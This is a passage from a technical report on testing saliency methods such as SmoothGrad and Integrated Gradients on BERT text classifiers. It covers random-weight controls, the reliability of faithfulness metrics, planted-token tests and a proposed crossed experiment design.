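If all pixels have random gradients of equal size, the sizes of the scores follow the picture, but their signs are random. The rank correlation with the original map therefore dropped to zero when the researchers kept the signs, but remained substantial when they used absolute values.

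*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compared Integrated Gradients with and without this multiplication. After an image network's weights were randomized, its maps resembled the originals about twice as much with the multiplication as without it. For BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, randomization made the scores dissimilar either way, with a median cosine similarity near zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the BERT result to embeddings having no strong pattern like the outline of an object, and to positive and negative products cancelling when summed for each token.

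This is less reassuring than it looks, because cosine similarity uses the signs of the scores and would be near zero even if their sizes still followed the input, as they did on images. The version without multiplication may also have passed only because its scores are rounding error. Beside their example sentence, Kokhlikyan and colleagues print what appears to be the total of its scores, which is 4.339 with the multiplication and 0.00000024 without it. A total that small fits the earlier argument that the entries of BERT's gradients sum to zero, leaving only rounding error. Rounding errors change completely when the weights change, so a method that outputs nothing else passes the test easily.

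On text, multiplying by the input could carry the length of each embedding into the scores. If gradients were equally long, a rare word's score would be about 1.5 times as large as a very common word's, as noted earlier. But BERT's normalisation step makes gradients shorter where embeddings are longer, and SmoothGrad's noise weakens this shortening. It is therefore hard to work out without an experiment whether SmoothGrad times input favours long embeddings on BERT, or by how much.

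A study that reports a good score for SmoothGrad times input therefore needs a control with random weights, scored with the same metric as the main result. The control should keep the trained embeddings and randomise everything above them, since randomising those too would destroy the structure in question. If the randomised network scored 0.10 on Bartička's film reviews, where chance is about 0.06, 0.04 of the overlap would not depend on what the classifier had learned.

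The share is probably modest. If one embedding in a 24-token sentence were 1.5 times as long as the others and all scores had random signs, that word would come first about 11% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. This is far below the 34% that SmoothGrad times input reached on BERT-base. But Atanasova and colleagues found that an untrained LSTM could account for more than half of a trained one's lead over random scores, so relying on the calculation alone would be unwise.

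Zafar and colleagues' results give another reason for caution. They replaced tokens, in ranked order, with an unknown-word marker until the prediction changed, and recorded the percentage replaced. A lower percentage is better. The table shows the results for their trained BERT classifiers.

| Ranking by | Financial news | SST-2 | IMDB | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad length | 68 | 46 | 45 | 27 |
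| SmoothGrad times input | 70 | 61 | 60 | 51 |
| Random scores | 72 | 61 | 58 | 51 |

SmoothGrad times input did no better than chance on three of the four datasets, whereas in Bartička's thesis it was among the best methods. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Zafar and colleagues tried noise with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.2, and found that 0.01 gave almost the same scores as the plain gradient. If they settled on a low value, their SmoothGrad times input was close to gradient times input, which works badly on BERT. The tests also differ, since Bartička's test measures agreement with people's word ratings.

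On the untrained classifiers, most methods beat random scores in this removal test. For BERT on SST-2, SmoothGrad required replacing 41% of the tokens, compared with 49% for random scores. An untrained classifier also responds to some tokens more than others, and a faithful method should find them, though Zafar and colleagues count this result as a failure. The result still means that beating random scores is not evidence that a method has found anything the classifier learned.

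The choice of task can also make a test misleading. If an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond most strongly to that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' original test, passed this version. In text classification, a short review with a single emotional word could cause the same problem.

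### Training that makes methods agree

Training choices can also make different saliency methods agree more on the same classifier. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, suspected that methods disagree partly because a network mixes information from all the words at every position. They therefore added a penalty called tying to the training objective:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i - x_i \rVert_2^2$$

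Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $h_i$ is the network's final internal representation at token $i$. The penalty keeps each representation close to the embedding of its own word.

The team compared Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two related methods on DistilBERT and on an LSTM with attention. On DistilBERT with SST, tying raised the average correlation between methods from 0.28 to 0.60, while classification F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.82. Agreement rose on all four datasets and both models. A second penalty, which discourages representations from all pointing in similar directions, helped less consistently.

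Jukić and colleagues measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores, because rank correlations give too much weight to unimportant words. In their example, two methods both give "great" by far the highest score in a seven-word sentence but rank the other six words in opposite orders. The rank correlation is −0.43 and Pearson's is 0.99.

More agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are more faithful, as Jukić and colleagues acknowledge. Methods with similar formulas can make the same mistakes, and on the LSTM two of the four agreed perfectly. In the planted-shortcut tests on BERT, gradient length differed from most other methods and was right. Tying may also work by making the classifier simpler. If each representation stays close to its own word, the classifier can combine words less, and saliency methods differ less on simple models. The better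 agreement would then be real but apply only to classifiers trained this way.

The methods agreed least on easy texts, which the classifier had labelled correctly after every epoch. On SST, the average correlation without tying was 0.24 for easy texts and 0.36 for ambiguous ones. Jukić and colleagues suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its class that small changes hardly affect the output, so gradients carry little information. If so, common ways of selecting test texts put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. For example, Bartička counts only correct predictions above a minimum confidence, which probably favours the texts on which gradients are least informative.

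## Experiments that would separate the causes

A low score can come from the saliency method, its settings, the reference answer, the metric or the trained model. An experiment has to change one of these and keep the others fixed to show which is responsible. The metric should be tested first, because if it doesn't give correct explanations high scores, it can't be used to judge the rest.

### Correct and random answers as controls

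Planting a shortcut in a classifier's training data can show researchers which token should rank first. Suppose the token "#0" decides the label and the accuracy checks have confirmed that the classifier uses it. A researcher can use the metric to score two rankings of the same text's tokens, one with "#0" at the top and one in random order. If the correct ranking doesn't score clearly better, the metric is at fault, at least for this classifier and these texts.

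How often the correct ranking should win depends on the length of the text. Suppose the metric removes the top two tokens of a 20-token sentence. A random ranking has "#0" among its top two 10% of the time, and in those cases neither ranking should score better. Even a perfect metric would therefore favour the correct ranking in only about 95% of sentences (90% plus half of the other 10%). A pass mark of 90% would be reasonable here, and it should be set before anyone sees the results.

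A reversed ranking is a useful third control. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) subtracts the score of the reversed explanation from that of the original, whereas most studies subtract the score of a random one. The tests used two small tabular datasets with 9 and 10 features, few enough to score every possible ranking (3,628,800 for 10 features). On the larger dataset, the difference put about 85% of pairs of explanations in the same order as the full metric did. Matching that took more than six random explanations per input, so the reversed ranking saves a lot of computation. But the difference only shows where an explanation stands on a given metric, so it will be wrong if the metric is wrong.

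*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used random noise to expose the out-of-distribution problem in a removal metric for images. On text, a random ranking removes more words like "the" and more fragments of split words than a ranking that favours adjectives, so a fairer random control would draw its tokens from the same kinds of words as those the method picked.

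### How the common text metrics did

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, ran a looser version of this control. They were prompted by cases such as the review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", where LIME's explanation was the best of four on one metric and the worst on another. They define a metric's *diagnosticity* as the probability that it favours the more faithful of two explanations:

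$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that $u$ gets the better score on metric $F$. The estimate uses 8,000 pairs of explanations for each combination of classifier and dataset. One explanation in each pair came from a real method, chosen at random from LIME, word omission, two versions of the gradient and two versions of Integrated Gradients. The other consisted of random scores. The table gives averages over SST, IMDB and a set of news articles, and lists how many times the classifier has to run for each explanation.

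| Metric | BERT | CNN | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Share of tokens removed before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Correlation of scores with output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Whether removing the top token changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best and take little compute. But even these ranked random scores higher in about a quarter of the pairs, so they are unreliable for judging a single explanation, and averages over hundreds of texts are safer.

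The 8.1% in the last row is far below the 50% that a coin toss would give, mostly because of ties. The metric can only be 0 or 1, removing one word rarely changes a prediction, and Chan and colleagues count a tie as a failure. A metric that ranked 8% of pairs correctly, ranked 2% incorrectly and tied on the rest would be uninformative about most texts but not misleading, since it would be right in 80% of the pairs where it didn't tie.

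The larger weakness is that nobody knows whether the "faithful" explanations were faithful. Chan and colleagues assume that anything computed from the model is very likely to be better than random scores, and they prove that the estimate is off by less than the probability that this assumption fails. That probability may not be small. If a share $s$ of the supposedly faithful explanations are really no better than random, then

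$$D_{\text{observed}} = (1-s)\, D_{\text{true}} + \tfrac{1}{2}s$$

One of the six methods was the mean of the gradient's entries, which on BERT can be only rounding error if the software keeps the signs. In that case $s = 1/6$, a perfect metric would get only 92%, and the 76.7% observed for comprehensiveness would correspond to a true value of 82%. LIME and word omission also score words by deleting them, which probably helps removal metrics pass. Chan and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a transparent model such as a linear regression, which would remove both problems.

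*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) used diagnosticity to compare soft removal metrics with the ordinary kind. Soft comprehensiveness averaged 0.529, against 0.394 for the ordinary version, and soft sufficiency averaged 0.462, against 0.349. The soft versions scored higher in 16 of 18 comparisons, but three of the four averages are below 0.5. Ties may again be responsible for the low averages, because these metrics set negative values to zero. Huang and Chan's later objection to soft sufficiency also applies here. If the random scores averaged one half and the real ones less, the random explanations kept more words and had an unfair advantage. These results alone therefore don't show that soft metrics pass the control.

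### Making the correct answer known by changing the model

A stricter test changes the model so that we know which of two explanations is right. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this for explanations that language models write in words. In one example, Zaman and Srivastava gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer, then asked both whether she is a singer. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first copy, so for that copy a good metric should score it higher than "she is a lawyer".

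They tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). The most reliable metric rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It scored between 0.51 and 0.61 on all eight combinations of task and model, and significantly above 0.5 on five. Another metric replaces the reasoning with dots. On the fact-checking task it scored 0.824 with Qwen and 0.280 with Gemma, so a metric that passes on one model can fail on another.

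Some of the failures may not be the metrics' fault. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to its supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies between capital cities. The edits apparently failed on that task, so the explanations labeled faithful may not have been. The multi-step reasoning task had only 200 pairs, which gives a standard error of 0.035, so even its highest score of 0.56 could be chance.

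Ties also had a large effect on the results. The metric that uses dots scored 0.008 on fact-checking when it recorded only whether Qwen's answer changed, and 0.824 when it recorded the change in probability.

The same design could be used to test saliency scores, although these numbers don't apply to them. A researcher could insert both "#0" and "@0" into every review and train two classifiers, one on labels decided by the first token and one on labels decided by the second. Each token would have to vary independently of the other, so that neither predicts the other. The correct ranking for one classifier is then wrong for the other, so a removal metric should favour "#0" on the first and "@0" on the second. This test is stricter than a comparison with random scores, because removing either token leaves the same kind of gap in the text. If the metric responds only to the gap, it will score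 both rankings alike.

### Testing a metric without a known answer

On ordinary data there is no known answer, but a metric should at least give stable results. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a framework that tests metrics in two ways. It adds noise too weak to change the prediction, after which a metric's scores and its ranking of methods should stay about the same. It also adds noise strong enough to change the prediction, after which the scores should change and get worse. MetaQuantus averages four measurements, each between 0 and 1, into a single number.

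They applied it to ten metrics on image data. On ImageNet, pixel-flipping, the image version of the removal metrics in this report, scored best, with 0.698. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the scores of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing them, scored worst, with 0.480.

No metric's combined number came near 1, but even a good metric probably couldn't reach it. One of the four measurements is the average p-value of a statistical test that compares scores before and after weak noise. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Pixel-flipping got 0.52 on this measurement, about as good as can be expected, so the practical ceiling for the combined number is nearer 0.88 than 1.

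The separate measurements are more informative. One is the share of saliency methods that keep their rank after weak noise is added. The ImageNet test compared three methods, so shuffling them at random would leave one third in place on average. Faithfulness correlation scored 0.34 with noise in the image and 0.33 with noise in the model's weights, so its rankings for single images were no more stable than random ones. Pixel-flipping scored 0.71 and 0.72, respectively.

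A metric that fails this test shouldn't be used to rank methods on single inputs. Passing is less informative, because even a metric that always gave the best score to whichever method highlighted the longest word would be perfectly stable under weak noise. Hedström and colleagues accept this limit and argue that without known answers we can test only a metric's reliability, not whether it measures the right thing.

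### Separating the ranking from the way features are removed

The way a removal metric removes parts of the input can by itself change which saliency method ranks first. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ranked the same saliency methods on 100 images under 40 set-ups, which combined five ways of filling in missing parts of an image with four patch sizes and two networks. Removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. They point out that someone promoting a particular method could pick the set-up in which it did best.

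They traced the disagreement to how far the output falls when patches are removed at random. Let $R$ be the average output during random removal, $M$ the average when the most important patches go first, and $L$ the average when the least important go first. A good explanation has a low $M$ and a high $L$. If the filling confuses the network, $R$ is already close to 0 and $M$ can hardly be lower, so the first test can't separate good methods from bad ones. If the filling is very gentle, $R$ is close to 1 and the second test has the same problem. Adding the two gains over random removal solves this:

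$$(R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

The random result cancels out in this symmetric measure. With it, the 40 set-ups gave only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the table.

A similar calculation for text would combine each way of removing words (mask tokens, unknown-word markers or deletion) with different numbers of words removed at a time. However, the symmetric measure would favour methods with signed scores, even when gradient lengths correctly describe how sensitive the classifier is. For a positive review, a signed method ranks criticism at the bottom, so removing the bottom words first raises the output and increases $L$. Gradient length has no sign, so it can't separate criticism from praise.

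Blücher and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad's noise raised the symmetric score of absolute gradients from 0.25 to 0.30 but lowered that of Integrated Gradients from 0.23 to 0.12. So even on images, whether noise helps depends on the method it is combined with. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) reports that, for methods that remove parts of an image, how the image was divided and smoothed mattered more than the choice of method. Comparing methods at one setting each would miss such effects.

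### Why agreement among methods can't settle it

An easier approach would be to trust whatever most saliency methods agree on. Researchers have often judged attention weights this way, treating a low correlation with other methods as evidence against attention. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested whether those other methods agree with each other. They applied the methods to the predictions of three separately trained DistilBERT classifiers on 500 texts from each of five datasets, and measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation.

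Integrated Gradients had correlations of 0.39 to 0.55 with Grad-SHAP, which is based on it, but 0.10 to 0.29 with LIME and 0.05 to 0.22 with DeepLIFT. Attention would fail a test of agreement with these methods, but each of them would also fail when compared with the others. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention.

High agreement between methods would not have proved much either, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros matched each other in the planted tests on BERT, but on one test both missed the planted token in 71% of texts.

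Neely and colleagues suggest that people check whether explanations match their intuition for the task. This may be sensible when choosing a display for content moderators, but it measures plausibility. If a classifier relies on a film's title, an accurate explanation would score poorly because people don't expect the title to matter.

### One crossed experiment

Most of the studies in this report changed only one or two parts of an evaluation, so their results are hard to combine. A crossed experiment varies several parts and tests every combination of their versions. The design below would be enough to test the competing explanations for SmoothGrad's poor scores.

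| Part | Versions |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Plain, and SmoothGrad at four noise levels |
| Reduction | Signed mean, L2 norm, dot product with the embedding |
| Classifier | BERT-base and an LSTM, ten seeds each, plus a random-weights copy of every classifier |
| Texts | SST-2 sentences and IMDB reviews, each with and without planted tokens |
| Metric | Overlap with a reference answer, comprehensiveness, and the symmetric removal measure |

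The design needs 80 trained classifiers (two types × four datasets × ten seeds). Half of them get masked fine-tuning, so that removing words is a fair test for at least that half. The copies with random weights keep the trained embeddings. For texts without planted tokens, the reference answer is the words that annotators highlighted in context.

**Noise.** The noise on each token should be proportional to the length of its embedding:

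$$\sigma_i = \rho\, \frac{\lVert x_i \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The noise vector is then about $\rho$ times as long as the embedding, for any number of entries $d$. Nobody knows the best value of $\rho$ in advance, so the experiment uses 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

Under the ranges assumed earlier, Bartička's lowest noise level corresponds to a value between about 0.4 and 1.1, so at least two of these levels add less noise than any level in the thesis. At every level, the experiment should also measure how often the classifier makes the same prediction on noisy copies as on the clean text.

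SmoothGrad averages gradients over 50 noisy copies of the input throughout. Random error inflates the length of the averaged gradient, especially at high noise, and this could be mistaken for an effect of the noise itself. Averaging the first 25 copies and the last 25 separately, then taking the dot product of the two averages, avoids this problem. The errors in the two averages are independent, so on average they add nothing to the dot product, which therefore estimates the squared length without inflation.

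Every version of the method explains each classifier's predictions on the same 500 test texts. If exactly one of two versions finds the planted token in 20% of the texts, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is about $\sqrt{0.2/500} = 0.02$, so a real difference of 0.05 would usually be detectable. Using the same 500 texts with ten classifiers does not produce 5,000 independent results, because a text that is difficult for one classifier is probably difficult for the others. Training classifiers with more seeds reduces the uncertainty from training, but more texts are needed to reduce the uncertainty from the choice of texts.

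With one plain gradient and 200 noisy ones for each text, the experiment takes about 16 million gradient calculations, half of them on copies with random weights. The three reductions add almost no computation because they all use the same gradients.

Choosing settings on the test texts would favor SmoothGrad, because it has twelve combinations of noise and reduction to choose from and the plain gradient has only three. If all were equally good and each measured score had an independent error of 0.02, the best of twelve would score about 0.033 too high and the best of three about 0.017, a false advantage of about 0.016 for SmoothGrad. The researchers should choose settings on 200 other texts and two extra classifiers per dataset, and publish the results for all fifteen combinations so that readers can see how much the choice mattered.

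### Splitting up the variation

The metrics have different scales, so each score first has to be converted to the share of the possible gain:

$$y = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{best known} - \text{random}}$$

On planted data, the best known ranking is the correct one. For removal metrics on ordinary texts, a beam search can supply it. A statistical model then divides the variation in $y$ among the parts of the evaluation:

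$$y = \mu + \text{method} + \text{setting} + \text{model} + \text{dataset} + \text{metric} + \text{interactions} + \text{seed} + \text{text} + \text{error}$$

*Method* means plain gradient or SmoothGrad, *setting* means the reduction and the noise level, and *model* means BERT or the LSTM. Only SmoothGrad has a noise level, so the effect of noise has to be estimated within SmoothGrad. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, a large interaction between method and metric means that the better method depends on the metric.

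The following success rates are invented to show the calculation. They are for planted tokens in short texts, with BERT and one noise level.

| Invented success rates | Signed mean | L2 norm | Dot product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The squared distances of the six scores from the overall average add up to 0.455. To find the method's share, we square the distance of each row average from the overall average, multiply by the number of scores in the row, three, and add the two results. This gives 0.032, or 7% of the total. The same calculation for the columns, with two scores in each, gives 0.340, or 75%. The remaining 0.083, or 18%, is the interaction.

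SmoothGrad's average is higher by 0.15 because it raised the score by 0.48 with one of the three reductions. It lowered the score by 0.02 with the other two, so the average doesn't show that smoothing helps in general. Testing SmoothGrad only with the signed mean would have given a failure rate of 60%, but reducing the same gradients by length found the token in 96% of texts. With 500 texts, that gap is more than 20 times its standard error, so the poor score in this row is attributed to a bad setting.

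The percentages depend on which versions the experiment includes. Leaving out the signed mean raises the method's share in this example from 7% to 18%, though no score changes. A claim like "settings matter ten times as much as the method" is therefore meaningless without the list of settings. The individual differences are easier to interpret, and the percentages are mainly useful for choosing which differences to examine.

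### From outcomes to verdicts

The next table lists the main outcomes, what each would imply, and the check a sceptic should ask for first.

| Outcome | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer does not clearly beat a random one | Metric | Do ties or a failed plant explain it? |
| SmoothGrad finds planted tokens with the L2 norm but not with the signed mean | Setting | Do both use the same gradients? |
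| SmoothGrad fails on planted data under every setting, while another method succeeds | Method | Was the range of settings fixed in advance? |
| Every method fails on planted data | Trained model or reference answer | Does swapping the planted token change the prediction? |
| SmoothGrad succeeds on planted data but does badly against human highlights | Reference answer | Do its top words affect the prediction on ordinary texts? |
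| SmoothGrad succeeds with some seeds and fails with others | Trained model | Do all the classifiers use the planted token? |
| A random-weights copy scores as well as the trained classifier | Metric or reference answer | Do word frequency, position or embedding length predict the scores? |
| SmoothGrad's rank reverses between two metrics that both pass the controls | The metrics measure different things | Does the reversal persist with new seeds and texts? |

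Bartička's argument depends on the fifth row, which is also the easiest to misinterpret. Planted tokens may be too easy, so SmoothGrad could find them and still rank the words of an ordinary review badly. In that case, the human highlights would not be to blame for its poor score. The removal metrics help distinguish these cases. If removing SmoothGrad's top words has little effect on the prediction, but removing another method's top words has a large effect, the problem is probably the method. If removing SmoothGrad's top words has a large effect and annotators didn't highlight them, the problem is the highlights.

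Researchers could also use harder planted data, in which each text contains several tokens that each shift the odds of a label slightly, instead of one token that always decides it. The classifier might learn only the strongest token, so they would have to swap the tokens one at a time to confirm how much it relies on each. A method that finds single tokens but fails on this data has a weakness that the single-token test doesn't reveal.

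In the last row, neither metric is necessarily wrong. Huang and Chan describe two ways to run the same removal test on a language model. After words are removed, the model either recalculates its attention or keeps the attention it calculated for the full text. The first version measures how the model performs without the words, including any shift of attention to others, and the second measures what the words contributed to the original calculation. A method could do well on one and badly on the other. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually the wrong question, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one prefers. Their argument is reasonable when both methods find the planted token. It doesn't excuse a method that misses the token under every setting, since no sensible definition of importance gives a low rank to the only token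 that decides the label.

A poor score can have several causes at once. For example, a badly trained classifier may need less noise, which would appear in the results as an interaction between seed and setting. The table helps decide which experiment to run next, but a single row is rarely enough to identify the cause.

### Testing explanations by using them

Another kind of test puts saliency scores to practical use and measures the result. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses them to steer language models, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal representations while it runs.

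1. Take a question with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, such as a true and a false one.
2. Use Integrated Gradients to score how much each token of the question favours the preferred answer.
3. Mask the three tokens with the highest scores and record how the model's internal representation changes. Do the same for the three with the lowest scores.
4. Repeat this for 50 examples, and extract the main direction of change for each group of tokens.
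5. Subtract the second direction from the first, and add the result to the model's representations when it answers new questions.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, steering with token scores raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) from 34.2% to 47.4%. A steering method without token scores reached 44.6%. On a test of general knowledge, the method with token scores left accuracy almost unchanged (69.3% before and 69.2% after), while the other lowered it to 51.5%.

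Nguyen and colleagues also compared Integrated Gradients with other attribution methods and preferred it, partly because plain gradients can fail where the output has levelled off. Such a comparison has an advantage over human highlights because no annotator has to decide which words should matter. If replacing Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad makes steering worse and nothing else has changed, SmoothGrad's scores were less useful for steering.

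A less useful method isn't necessarily less faithful. The procedure needs signed scores because it treats tokens that favour the good answer differently from those that favour the bad one. It gets these scores by summing the entries of each token's vector. This is sensible for Integrated Gradients, whose formula has already multiplied the gradients by the input. For plain SmoothGrad, the sum is only the signed mean without the division, and an L2 norm couldn't replace it because it has no sign. SmoothGrad could therefore score worse because of how each vector is reduced to one number, so a fair comparison would have to include SmoothGrad times input.

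The later steps can also hide differences between methods. The procedure uses only six tokens per question and combines 50 questions into one direction, so many errors in the scores may average out. Two methods could steer equally well even if one is much more accurate on single texts. Choosing the six tokens at random would show how much of the improvement depends on the scores. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the quality of the scores varies with the model and the baseline, and that changing representations based on such scores may not correct the model's behaviour.

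A closer test for text classifiers would be to have developers repair a shortcut, a planted token that predicts the label in the training data. Without knowing which token was planted, they would use the highlights to decide which tokens to delete from the training data, retrain the classifier and test it on reviews in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The gain in accuracy would indicate whether the highlights helped. Because the gain would also depend on the developers' skill and on how obvious the token is, each saliency method would need several developers, and one group would need to work with random highlights for comparison.
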